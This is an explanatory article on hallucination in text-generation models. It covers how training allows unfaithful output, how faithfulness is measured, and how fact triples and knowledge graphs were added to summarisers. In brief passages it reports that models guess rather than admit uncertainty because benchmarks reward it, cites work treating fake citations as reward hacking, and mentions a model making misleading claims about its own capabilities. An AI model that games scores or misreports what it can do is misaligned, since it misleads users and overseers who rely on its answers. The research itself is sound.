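# Reducing hallucination in text generation with injected knowledge, tree decoders and hallucinated negatives

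## What hallucination is and why ordinary training allows it

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that reads one text and writes another, such as a summariser, a translation system or a chatbot that answers from a document. Its output is usually fluent but often contains statements that the input does not support, which researchers call hallucination. How much this matters depends on the use. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a machine translation of medicine instructions, where invented content could endanger a patient's life. The survey covers summarisation, dialogue, question answering, translation and the description of data tables, and groups the remedies that researchers had tried in each. Three of those remedies are to give the model facts explicitly, to make it build or obey a structure while it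 writes, and to train it against hallucinated texts.

### How the model writes

The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, for instance, used a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens. In the classic design an encoder turns every input token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects both the token and its surroundings. A decoder then writes the output one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, the system picks one (the most probable, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), and the choice joins the text so far. For a source $x$ and an output $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole output is the product of the steps:

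$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the output tokens before position $t$. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, describe generation as a search for the sequence that scores highest on this measure. The source's support for a sequence affects the result only to the extent that training has made supported sequences more probable.

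Attention is the operation that moves information between positions. For the position that needs information the model computes a query vector, and for every position that might supply it a key vector and a value vector. The match between query and key sets a weight, and the result is the weighted average of the values:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

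The softmax turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. An encoder-decoder model uses attention among the input tokens, among the output tokens written so far, and from the output back to the input. The decoder gets information about the source only through the last of these, called cross-attention. Ji and colleagues note that if the cross-attention weights fall on the wrong part of the input, the output can mix up facts about two similar entities.

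Most of today's large language models have no separate encoder. The source, any instruction and the output form one sequence, and a single decoder attends to everything that came before. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes the early method for making such a model summarise, which was to give it the document, add a prompt such as "TL;DR", and let it continue. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shift to decoder-only models mostly to the success of the GPT series rather than to a weakness of encoder-decoders. In their comparison, at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters, decoder-only models made better use of computing power in pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. Encoder-decoders caught up after training on instructions. The product formula applies to both designs, with the prompt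 in place of $x$, and the training that goes with it has the same weaknesses in both.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

Take an invented source text: "Lars Holm founded Norvik. Anna Berg joined it in 2019, and Holm left in 2021." A knowledge graph stores such content as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object:

- (Lars Holm, founded, Norvik)
- (Anna Berg, joined, Norvik)
- (Lars Holm, left, Norvik)

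A triple has no slot for a date, so the years need separate triples, such as (Anna Berg, joined Norvik in, 2019) and (Lars Holm, left Norvik in, 2021).

Suppose a model summarises this source as "Anna Berg founded Norvik". Every word comes from the source, but the sentence names the wrong founder. Ji and colleagues call this an intrinsic hallucination, one that contradicts the source. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, in which Jenny likes dancing and Bob likes playing football, but the summary has Jenny playing football. Now suppose the model writes "Norvik, a software firm". This is an extrinsic hallucination, one that a reader can neither confirm nor refute from the source, because the source doesn't mention what Norvik does.

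Maynez and colleagues, from whom the survey took the two terms, defined them a little differently. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the document, and an extrinsic one adds material that a reader could not infer from it. By their test, "Anna Berg founded Norvik" is intrinsic even if a company can have two founders.

An extrinsic hallucination may be true. If Norvik does make software, the phrase is factual because it agrees with the world, but it is still not faithful, because faithfulness means agreement with the given source. In one example from Maynez and colleagues, a model correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article did not give the year. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions where they improve a summary, while Ji and colleagues report that most of the literature is wary of them. There is some basis for this wariness, since over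 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations that Maynez and colleagues examined were erroneous.

These definitions are harder to apply to chatbots, which often answer without a source text. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefines an intrinsic hallucination as one inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic hallucination as one inconsistent with the model's training data. Under this definition, a model whose training data ended in 2023 is out of date but not hallucinating if it names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) also counts contradictions of external reality as extrinsic, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the terms "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination" instead. Rates of "extrinsic hallucination" from papers of different years may therefore measure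 different things. For tasks with a source text, such as summarisation and translation, the earlier definitions of Ji and colleagues remain more practical, because anyone with the source can apply them.

### What the loss rewards

Training for such a task starts from pairs of a source and a reference, the human-written output that the model should learn to reproduce. The standard method, maximum-likelihood training, adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the references as probable as possible. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, write the quantity to minimise, the loss, as

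$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}-\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t};\theta)$$

where $D$ is the set of training pairs. During training the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$ always come from the reference, whatever the model would have written in their place. This practice is called teacher forcing.

Suppose the reference for the Norvik source is "Holm founded Norvik and left in 2021", with each name treated as one token. If the model gives "Holm" a probability of 0.6 at the first position, the loss there is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. The loss is the same whether the other 0.4 goes to "Norvik", which could begin the faithful sentence "Norvik lost its founder in 2021", or to "Anna", which could begin the false sentence "Anna Berg founded Norvik". Training thus favours the reference over all other texts, but it does not penalise a false summary more than a good paraphrase. Maynez and colleagues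 likewise observe that a summary can be inconsistent with its source and still have a reasonable likelihood under the model.

In principle this need not matter. A model that reproduced the distribution of its training texts exactly would make only the errors those texts contain. Kalai and colleagues point out that such a match would take a prohibitive amount of data, and they prove that well-fitted models will err even when the training data are free of errors. Their argument turns the model into a classifier, by using its own probabilities to sort a half-and-half mixture of valid texts and random errors. They then show that

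$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

The left side is the rate at which the model generates errors, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the rate at which the classifier sorts texts wrongly. The fraction compares the number of valid texts with the number of possible errors, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after pretraining. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the classifier can't reliably tell right from wrong unless the model has seen the fact, and wrong dates far outnumber right ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

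The bound applies more to details a model adds from memory, as in "Norvik, a software firm", than to misreadings of a source it has been given. Kalai and colleagues add that later training does not remove hallucination, because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so models score better by guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues' analysis names both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess but does not separate the two by experiment.

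### References that go beyond their source

The loss also treats every reference as correct, but many are unfaithful to their sources, often because of how researchers assembled the data. XSum, a widely used summarisation dataset, pairs 226,711 BBC articles with the one-sentence introductions that journalists wrote for them. These introductions include facts that are missing from the rest of the article. Maynez and colleagues asked three annotators to check the references of 500 articles, and in 76.9% of them all three agreed on at least one hallucinated word. Extrinsic hallucinations appeared in 73.1% of the references and intrinsic ones in 7.4%. The WikiBio dataset pairs the fact box of a Wikipedia biography with the article's first sentence, and Ji and colleagues cite a finding that 62% of those sentences contain information missing from the box.

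A model trained with log loss cannot ignore references that contain facts missing from the source, because the loss, −log *p*, grows without limit as the probability *p* that the model gives a reference approaches zero. If a reference reads "Software firm Norvik lost its founder in 2021", training raises the probability of "Software" even if nothing in the source indicates the firm's industry. The model can learn that summaries of company news tend to open with an industry, and it will then supply one for the next company as well. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) found an example in Gigaword, a set of news headlines, where a headline about a Microsoft release adds the word "Thursday". Of 300 headlines that they sorted by hand, 35% required facts absent from the accompanying text. Those headlines had an average loss of 34.3, against 20.5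 for the rest, so they account for a large share of the training loss.

Kang and Hashimoto then trained a model on all the data and, in a second phase, ignored the examples with the highest loss. Crowd workers rated its headlines at 3.79 for factual accuracy. Headlines from an ordinary model with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and returns the most probable, scored 3.51, and the human references scored 3.63. Their system also discarded its less probable candidates during generation, so the gain cannot be attributed to the cleaner training alone.

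Models can hallucinate more than the data they learned from, so bad references are only part of the explanation. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, had two linguists label 200 human replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which one speaker has a snippet of text to draw on. They found 62% wholly or partly hallucinated. Their definition was broad enough to count personal opinions, but they applied it to models as well. GPT-2, a decoder-only model, hallucinated in 81.2% of its replies after training on these conversations, and a system built on the encoder-decoder BART did so in 68.5%. The rate fell to 36% for a version of GPT-2 with control tokens that steer it towards the snippet, but 42% of its replies were uncooperative, mostly because they copied large chunks of the snippet with no regard to the conversation.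 On XSum, the four models that Maynez and colleagues had annotated made intrinsic errors in 16.9% to 19.9% of summaries, more than twice the rate in the references.

### Never training on its own mistakes

Part of that excess may come from teacher forcing, in which the decoder always continues a correct beginning during training, although in use it must continue its own output. This mismatch is known as exposure bias. If the decoder opens the Norvik summary with "Anna Berg", which the reference does not, it may then give "founded" a high probability because so many company summaries begin with a person and that verb.

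Wang and Sennrich tested the link to hallucination in German-to-English translation. They trained models on medical text and tested them on IT, law, the Koran and film subtitles. They counted a translation as a hallucination only if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source, a narrower definition than the one used for summaries. The rate was 1% to 2% on medical text and 33% to 35% on the other domains. A line from the Koran about not listening to those who deny came out as "Do not drive or use machines", the kind of sentence found in a medicine leaflet. Outside its domain, the model gave the right translation a higher probability than a random medical sentence only in the first few tokens. After that the two were about equally probable, so a translation that started wrong lost little probability later on, which may explain the hallucinations.

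Wang and Sennrich then continued training with a method that samples whole translations from the model and penalises each according to its distance from the reference, so the model learns from its own output. Hallucinations in the other domains fell to between 26% and 29%. The improvement was only partial, and they acknowledge earlier work that considers the role of exposure bias overstated.

The issue has carried over to large language models because fine-tuning them on example answers uses the same loss and the same teacher forcing, as *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) points out. In *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model that had learned from the reasoning of larger models accumulated errors quickly once it had to continue its own text. Training on the model's own output is now common, but the larger model's guidance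 on how to continue became less reliable when the small model's text had gone wrong. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) also cites evidence that a model's own output is not always the best training data and that its value depends on the stage of training.

### Where the three remedies act

Injected triples change the model's input. Given (Lars Holm, founded, Norvik) as a unit, the model has less to work out from the sentence about who founded what, although the loss can stay the same. Tree decoders and constrained decoding change how the model generates text. A tree decoder has to determine which word is the subject of "founded" while it produces the sentence, and a constrained decoder cannot choose a token that breaks the structure it has been given. Hallucinated negatives add examples to avoid during training, such as "Anna Berg founded Norvik", so that training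 distinguishes among wrong outputs, which the maximum-likelihood loss does not do.

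## How hallucination is measured

Most experiments on the three remedies report automatic scores, because people take much longer to check a summary against its source. Some scores compare the output with the reference and others with the source, so a system can do well on one score and badly on another.

### Word overlap

ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, compares the output with the reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Papers normally report each as an F1 score:

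$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision $P$ is the share of the output that also occurs in the reference, and recall $R$ is the share of the reference that also occurs in the output.

ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in words between a summary and a reference, so a false summary can score higher than a faithful one. If the reference is "Holm founded Norvik and left in 2021", the false summary "Berg founded Norvik and left in 2021" shares six of its seven words and scores 0.86. The faithful summary "Norvik lost its founder in 2021" shares only three words and scores 0.46. The same problem appears with real systems. *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization* (Zhu, Hinthorn and colleagues, 2020) compared systems on CNN/DailyMail, a set of 312,000 news articles with summaries. BottomUp scored 0.69 points higher on ROUGE-1 (on a 100-point scale) than the paper's own system, FASum, but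 human raters gave BottomUp 2.32 out of 3 for factual consistency and FASum 2.74.

Knowledge F1, common in dialogue research, applies the same formula to the output and the source snippet, so an unfaithful reference can't distort the score. The score still doesn't depend on word order or grammatical roles. Every word of "Anna Berg founded Norvik" occurs in the Norvik source, so the sentence gets 0.42, while "Norvik lost its founder in 2021" gets 0.29.

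### Checking claims against the source

An entailment classifier estimates whether one text follows from another. FactCC, the best known of those for summaries, takes an article $A$ and a summary sentence $C$ and returns a probability $f(A,C)$ that the sentence is correct. The score of a summary $S$ with $k$ sentences is the average:

$$f(A,S)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}f(A,C_i)$$

The classifier's training data come from reference summaries. According to Zhu and colleagues, the original sentences count as correct, and so do versions that a program has translated into another language and back. To create incorrect examples, a program swaps an entity or a pronoun or inserts a negation. The data therefore contain many errors like "Berg" in place of "Holm" but few like "a software firm", which adds new information.

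Zhu and colleagues also found that FactCC performed worse when trained on one dataset and applied to another, so they trained a separate version for XSum. With that version, their systems scored between 78.0 and 83.4 out of 100. *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021) reports a FactCC score of 23.92 for BART on XSum. The gap probably reflects differences between the classifiers more than between the summarisers, and FactCC scores from different papers are not comparable.

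Question-answering scores compare answers drawn from a summary with answers drawn from its article. In *FEQA* (2020), a program turns the summary's statements into questions, a second model answers them from the article, and the score depends on whether the answers match. If the summary says "Anna Berg founded Norvik", the program might ask who founded Norvik, and the article's answer, Lars Holm, would expose the error. *QuestEval* also generates questions from the article, answers them from the summary, and takes the harmonic mean of the two results. This measures coverage as well as faithfulness, so a summary that leaves out Holm's departure loses points even if everything in it is true.

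The relation matching rate of Zhu and colleagues compares triples. An extraction tool turns both article and summary into triples, and each summary triple falls into one of three classes. It is a correct hit ($C$) if the article contains the same triple. It is a wrong hit ($W$) if the article has a triple that differs only in the subject or only in the object, as (Anna Berg, founded, Norvik) differs from (Lars Holm, founded, Norvik). Anything else is a miss ($M$). The two versions of the rate are

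$$\mathrm{RMR}_1=100\cdot\frac{C}{C+W}\qquad\mathrm{RMR}_2=100\cdot\frac{C}{C+W+M}$$

A triple for "Norvik, a software firm" would be a miss, so RMR₁ excludes it. RMR₂ includes it, but also counts "Holm established Norvik" as a miss because the article uses "founded". The rate correlated at 0.43 with human ratings of factual consistency.

### Errors marked by hand

To test such scores, researchers need summaries in which people have marked the errors. Cao and Wang hired two fluent English speakers to mark the incorrect text in 600 summaries of articles from XSum and CNN/DailyMail. BART generated half of the summaries, and PEGASUS, another encoder-decoder model, generated the other half. The annotators distinguished intrinsic from extrinsic errors, but used "extrinsic" more narrowly than Ji and colleagues do. If a statement was not in the article but Wikipedia confirmed it, they labelled it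 world knowledge rather than an error. Even under this narrower definition, 58.7% of the BART summaries on XSum had at least one extrinsic error.

Cao and Wang correlated each automatic score with the number of errors in a summary and with the share of its tokens inside an error. A useful score should have a correlation near −1, because summaries with higher scores should contain fewer errors.

| Correlation with | QuestEval | FactCC | ROUGE-L |
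|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens in errors, XSum | −0.43 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| Number of errors, XSum | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Share of tokens in errors, CNN/DailyMail | −0.33 | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| Number of errors, CNN/DailyMail | −0.29 | −0.12 | −0.08 |

On XSum, QuestEval accounts for about 18% of the variation in the share of erroneous tokens, ROUGE-L for under 2%, and FactCC for practically none, as measured by squared correlation. Noisy human labels may explain some of this weakness, because they lower every correlation. The annotators' agreement on XSum was only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cao and Wang cite earlier work in which FactCC and ROUGE-L tracked human judgement reasonably well, so the result may depend on the systems and the data.

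A higher ROUGE score is hardly evidence of less hallucination, although a sharp fall can show that a method has damaged the summaries in other ways. A gain on FactCC needs support from human judges. A gain on QuestEval is moderate evidence that errors have become rarer, but its size is hard to interpret. On XSum, one system that Cao and Wang trained with hallucinated negatives scored only 0.26 QuestEval points above ordinary BART, yet judges found it more factual than BART in 31.3% of comparisons and less factual in 7.0%. Averages over thousands of summaries are steadier than scores for single ones because random mistakes cancel out, but averaging does not remove a metric's bias towards one system's style of writing.

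### When the scores disagree

Cao and Wang also used FactCC to choose summaries, picking the highest-scoring of six BART candidates for each XSum article. The average FactCC score rose from 23.92 to 38.45, but QuestEval fell slightly, from 33.09 to 32.95, and ROUGE-L fell from 37.14 to 36.55. Three judges compared the chosen summaries with ordinary BART's for 100 articles, without seeing the systems' names. They considered the chosen summary more factual in 23.7% of cases, less factual in 4.7%, and tied in the rest.

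The FactCC gain may be an artefact. Picking the highest of six scores raises the average even if the classifier scores at random, and on this dataset FactCC had almost no correlation with the share of erroneous tokens. QuestEval, the better validated score, showed no improvement. Cao and Wang inspected the output and found that the method could select summaries that contained peculiar words and happened to score highly on FactCC, but were no more factual.

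But the judges preferred the chosen summaries five times as often as the ordinary ones. FactCC could have contributed to that result despite its poor correlation, which measures how well it ranks summaries of different articles. Reranking only requires comparing summaries of the same article, which is easier if some articles get low scores whatever the summary. The drop in QuestEval may reflect lost coverage. The judges rated the chosen summaries less informative in 12.3% of cases and more informative in 3.3%, and a summary that omits a doubtful detail can answer fewer questions about the article.

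The human judgments are the stronger evidence, so reranking probably did make some summaries more accurate, with some loss of information. The 14.5-point rise in FactCC adds little because the method selected for that score directly. The same caution applies to any system that is trained using a score and then evaluated on it. QuestEval was also an unreliable substitute for the judges here. The judges also compared ordinary BART with three systems trained on negative examples, two using hallucinated summaries and one using summaries of other articles. QuestEval ranked those three in the same order as the judges' margins did, but it placed the reranked summaries last of the four, while the judges' margin placed them second.

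### Copying looks like faithfulness

A system can also reduce its errors by copying more of the source. *FEQA* reports that factual errors become more frequent as summaries become more abstractive, meaning that they reuse less of the source's wording. A system that returned the first sentence of every article would almost never hallucinate, but it would summarise poorly. A method that happens to encourage copying will therefore appear to improve faithfulness.

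Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, measured how much of the apparent progress in faithfulness came from copying. They divided the Gigaword headlines into four groups by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that come from the source. They then trained a separate BART model on each group, with nothing in the training to promote faithfulness. Three crowd workers judged each model's output for 200 articles, and the faithfulness score is the percentage of their verdicts that were "faithful". The four models' scores show how much faithfulness copying alone can produce, and a method counts as a real improvement only if it scores higher at the same coverage.

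| System (Gigaword) | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| BART, lowest-coverage quarter | 50.25 | 71.83 |
| BART, second quarter | 60.57 | 79.50 |
| BART, third quarter | 73.64 | 86.67 |
| BART, highest-coverage quarter | 86.94 | 89.17 |
| BART, all the data | 76.12 | 83.33 |
| Loss truncation | 79.55 | 87.17 |
| Training on tokens judged factual | 78.23 | 86.33 |
| Selector | 64.58 | 84.17 |

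Loss truncation, Kang and Hashimoto's method of dropping the examples with the highest loss, gained almost four points of faithfulness over ordinary BART, but it also copied more. A straight line between the two nearest control models gives a faithfulness of about 87.8 at the same coverage, slightly above loss truncation's 87.17, so copying can explain the whole gain. Copying can also explain the gain on Gigaword from a method that trains only on tokens that an automatic checker accepts as factual, but that method beat the controls on Wikihow, a dataset of how-to instructions.

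Systems can also become more faithful without copying more. Ladhak and colleagues built a selector that picks, from the outputs of the four control models, the most abstractive one it classifies as faithful. The selected headlines were more faithful than those of ordinary BART and copied less. The selector was a version of FactCC, trained further on human judgements because the original classifier did not transfer well to these datasets. This suggests that reranking with a classifier can work without extra copying if the classifier was trained on real errors.

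Few papers train such controls. An easier check is to count the word sequences in a summary that do not occur in the article. Zhu and colleagues did this on XSum to show that FASum's gains did not come from copying, and its share of new sequences was close to that of the human references. The count can rule out heavy copying, but the new wording may be hallucinated.

### Language-model judges and current models

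Researchers now often use a large language model as a judge. The judge receives the source, the output and grading instructions, and returns a verdict on whether the source supports the output's claims. It can read long documents and recognise paraphrases that word overlap misses, but it makes mistakes. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), human raters checked a judge that looked for contradictions in answers about images. The raters agreed with 63.4% of the contradictions the judge flagged, and the judge caught 78.3% of the contradictions the raters found. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) concludes that both language-model judges and specially trained detectors still struggle to identify hallucinations. The instructions for its own judge, FaithJudge, include human-annotated examples.

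The company Vectara runs a public test of hallucination in summaries. Each model has to summarise more than 7,700 articles using only the information in the article, and a trained detector gives every summary a score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. When the current version started in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Larger models that reason before answering had higher rates, with Gemini 3 Pro at 13.6% and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all above 10%. Vectara leaves refusals out of the rate. It separately reports how many articles each model summarised and the average length of the summaries, but neither figure measures how much a model copied from the articles.

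Other tests give quite different numbers. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists a hallucination rate of 6.65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11.94% for GPT-4.1. On FACTS Grounding, which tests whether long answers stay within a given document, Cheng and colleagues report that 74.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and 45.6% of GPT-4.1's were accurate. The tasks explain part of the difference. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind launches new AI fact checking benchmark*, FACTS Grounding includes question answering and rephrasing as well as summaries, uses documents of up to 32,000 tokens, and averages the verdicts of several judge models. Its failure rate therefore doesn't measure hallucination in summaries alone.

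The newsletter writer Doroshenko reported that GPT-5.2 led FACTS Grounding in March 2026 with 76.17%, so even the best model failed on almost a quarter of the answers. Later that year, OpenAI's announcement of a newer model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave its rate on an internal hallucination benchmark as 4.2%, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The accompanying text discusses misleading claims that the model makes about its own capabilities. If the benchmark measures such claims, the 4.2% does not indicate how often GPT-6 Astra adds unsupported content to a summary.

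## Adding fact triples to an encoder-decoder model

The triples that help a model stay faithful can come from the source text, in which case they add no information and only make explicit who did what. In their survey of summarisation, Huang and colleagues trace intrinsic errors to models that misunderstand a document's facts and combine parts of different facts, and they note that most early remedies targeted these errors. Triples can also come from an external knowledge graph, which dialogue systems use because a good reply often needs a fact that nobody in the conversation has mentioned.

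### Facts through a second encoder

In *Faithful to the Original*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017) built FTSum, which writes a headline from the first sentence of a news article in the Gigaword data. They had found that nearly 30% of the headlines from an ordinary encoder-decoder misstated the source. One source sentence reported that the repatriation of Bosnian Muslims was postponed after the UN refugee agency pulled out of a joint scheme to return them. The ordinary model wrote a headline in which the Muslims were the subject of "postponed" and the agency pulled out of Bosnia. The model tended to use the words closest to a verb as its subject and object.

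FTSum gets its triples from an open information extraction (OpenIE) tool, which finds a subject, a relation and an object in a sentence without a fixed list of relations. The tool extracts three overlapping triples from "I saw a cat sitting on the desk", and FTSum keeps only the longest. Because the tool finds no triples in about 15% of the sentences, FTSum adds pairs, such as a subject and its verb, from a dependency parser, which identifies which word depends on which. FTSum then turns each fact into a short phrase, such as "I saw cat sitting on desk".

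One encoder reads the sentence and another reads the phrases. At each step $t$, attention produces one context vector from the sentence, $c^x_t$, and one from the facts, $c^r_t$. A small network computes a gate $g_t$ from the two, and the decoder uses the mixture

$$c_t = g_t\odot c^x_t+(1-g_t)\odot c^r_t$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A gate near 1 favours the sentence, and a gate near 0 favours the facts. The average settled at 0.415 after training, so the facts had slightly more weight. Among the hundred cases with the highest gates, 10 had no extracted facts and nearly 60 had facts with a placeholder for a rare word. The model had apparently learned to rely on the sentence when the extraction was poor.

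Cao, Wei and colleagues sorted the headlines for 100 test sentences by hand. The ordinary model produced 68 faithful headlines and 27 false ones, while FTSum produced 87 and 6. The rest were too incomplete to judge. ROUGE-1 also rose, from 34.23 to 37.27. Copying may explain part of the gain in faithfulness, because where the gate was lowest, the fact phrase was often already a suitable headline, such as a report that a country's share prices had risen by some percentage.

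### From separate facts to a graph

FTSum resets its fact encoder after every phrase, so "Lars Holm founded Norvik" and "Lars Holm left Norvik" are not connected until the decoder reads them. Huang and colleagues say graphs were meant to address this weakness. In a graph, both facts share the nodes for Holm and Norvik.

FASum, the summariser of Zhu and colleagues, builds such a graph for each article. OpenIE extracts an average of 165.4 triples from a CNN/DailyMail article and 84.5 from an XSum article. For every triple $(s,r,o)$, FASum creates a node for each part and connects $s$ to $r$ and $r$ to $o$. The relation therefore has its own vector, which the decoder can attend to. The six nodes for the three Norvik triples are Lars Holm, Anna Berg, Norvik, "founded", "joined" and "left". Holm has an edge to "founded", but Berg does not. Because the edges have no direction, they do not show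 whether Holm founded Norvik or Norvik founded Holm. The model has to infer that from the words in the nodes and from the article.

A small recurrent network reads the words of each node and produces its initial vector. Two layers of graph attention then update the vectors. Graph attention is ordinary attention in which each node attends only to its neighbours. Huang, Wu and Wang (2020), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward*, use a similar graph in their system ASGARD. With a single set of attention weights, their version of the layer is

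$$\hat v_i=v_i+\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}\alpha_{ij}W_0v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\big((W_1v_i)^{\top}(W_2v_j)\big)$$

where $\mathcal N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of node $i$ and the $W$ matrices are learned. Each layer moves information by one edge. After two layers, the vector for "founded" contains information from Lars Holm but none from Anna Berg, whose node is three edges away.

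The graph encoder works alongside the text encoder, and the decoder reads the output of both. Each decoder layer computes the usual cross-attention over the article's tokens and a separate cross-attention over the nodes. If $s_i$ is the decoder's vector at position $i$ and $e_j$ the final vector of node $j$, then

$$\beta_{ij}=s_i^{\top}e_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\beta_{ij})}{\sum_{k}\exp(\beta_{ik})},\qquad u_i=\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}e_j$$

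Suppose the decoder has just written "Holm", and the match $\beta$ is 2 for "founded", 1 for "left" and 0 for the other four nodes. The weights are 0.52 for "founded", 0.19 for "left" and 0.07 for each of the others. The resulting vector $u_i$, which consists mostly of "founded", helps determine the next token. The training loss is still the ordinary loss on the reference. It does not reward the decoder for attending to the right node, or for using $u_i$ at all.

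ASGARD connects the graph and the text more closely. It merges all mentions of an entity into one node, so "it" in "Anna Berg joined it" becomes part of the Norvik node. The initial node vectors come from the document encoder. The decoder attends to the graph first and uses the result to guide its attention over the document. After ordinary training, a reinforcement learning stage rewards summaries for their ROUGE scores and for how well they help a question-answering model fill in blanks. A program makes each question by removing the subject and object from a triple in the reference summary, as in "___ increases ___". The model reads the generated summary and chooses among four pairs, such as "Federal Reserve" and "interest rates". The reward depends on the probability the model gives to the correct pair.

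### What the graph changed

Without the graph, FASum is an ordinary encoder-decoder. Adding the graph raised the FactCC score from 85.0 to 87.8 on CNN/DailyMail and from 80.6 to 81.5 on XSum. FactCC is a weak measure of errors, but human raters also preferred the version with the graph on CNN/DailyMail, giving it 2.74 out of 3 for factual consistency, compared with 2.59 for the version without it. The relation matching rate, which compares triples in the summary with triples in the article, rose much more, from 53.8 to 65.0 in the version that ignores misses. This metric favours FASum because it relies on the same kind of extracted triples that FASum receives as input.

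Huang, Wu and Wang had three judges check summaries of 100 New York Times articles for different kinds of error. The table gives the share of summaries in which at least two judges found each kind.

| Error | No graph | ASGARD | BART | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing subject, object or clause | 22% | 9% | 12% | 10% |
| Fact given without its context | 26% | 14% | 15% | 10% |
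| Content absent from the article | 9% | 23% | 16% | 21% |

The errors in the top row are close to intrinsic hallucinations, and ASGARD made fewer than half as many as the version without a graph. But the share of summaries with added content, which corresponds to extrinsic hallucination, rose from 9% to 23%. The version without a graph also lacked ASGARD's fill-in reward, so neither change can be attributed to the graph alone.

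The reward may well have caused the increase in added content. Its questions come from human-written reference summaries, 21% of which contained material that was not in the article. For example, a reference could place an event in Massachusetts when the article mentioned only Boston. A generated summary that repeats such additions can score better on the questions. The graph contains only what the article states, but the decoder can still write something else. This fits the survey's view that such methods mainly address intrinsic errors.

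### How much pretraining replaced the graph

FASum starts from random weights. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that its graph module prevents them from simply loading pretrained weights. Meanwhile, pretrained models such as BART and UniLM became the standard starting point. Zhu and colleagues also tested UniLM, so the effects of the graph and of pretraining can be compared with the same baseline.

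| Measure | Neither | Graph (FASum) | Pretraining (UniLM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC, CNN/DailyMail | 85.0 | 87.8 | 87.2 |
| FactCC, XSum | 80.6 | 81.5 | 83.2 |
| Relation matching, CNN/DailyMail | 53.8 | 65.0 | 60.0 |
| Human rating of consistency, CNN/DailyMail | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.65 |
| ROUGE-1, CNN/DailyMail | 41.03 | 40.53 | 43.33 |
| ROUGE-1, XSum | 31.44 | 30.28 | 42.14 |

On CNN/DailyMail, pretraining raised FactCC scores about four fifths as much as the graph did, and human ratings about two fifths as much. On XSum, where summaries reuse less of the article's wording, pretraining raised FactCC scores almost three times as much as the graph did. Pretraining also brought the summaries closer to the references, while the graph made them slightly less similar. The comparison is rough because UniLM differs from the baseline in more than its pretraining.

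Cao and Wang later compared FASum with BART, which they had fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail in the ordinary way.

| System (CNN/DailyMail) | QuestEval | FactCC | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 50.94 | 49.07 | 40.82 |
| FASum | 50.73 | 50.58 | 37.18 |

QuestEval, the better validated of the two factuality scores, slightly favours BART. But it also measures coverage, and FASum's lower ROUGE-L suggests that its summaries left out more of what the references include. FASum's lead on FactCC could therefore reflect a real advantage in accuracy. This is uncertain because Cao and Wang, who describe FASum's gains as incremental, did not include it in their human evaluation. If the two models are about equally faithful, BART is more practical because it needs no extraction tool or extra module and its summaries are closer to the references.

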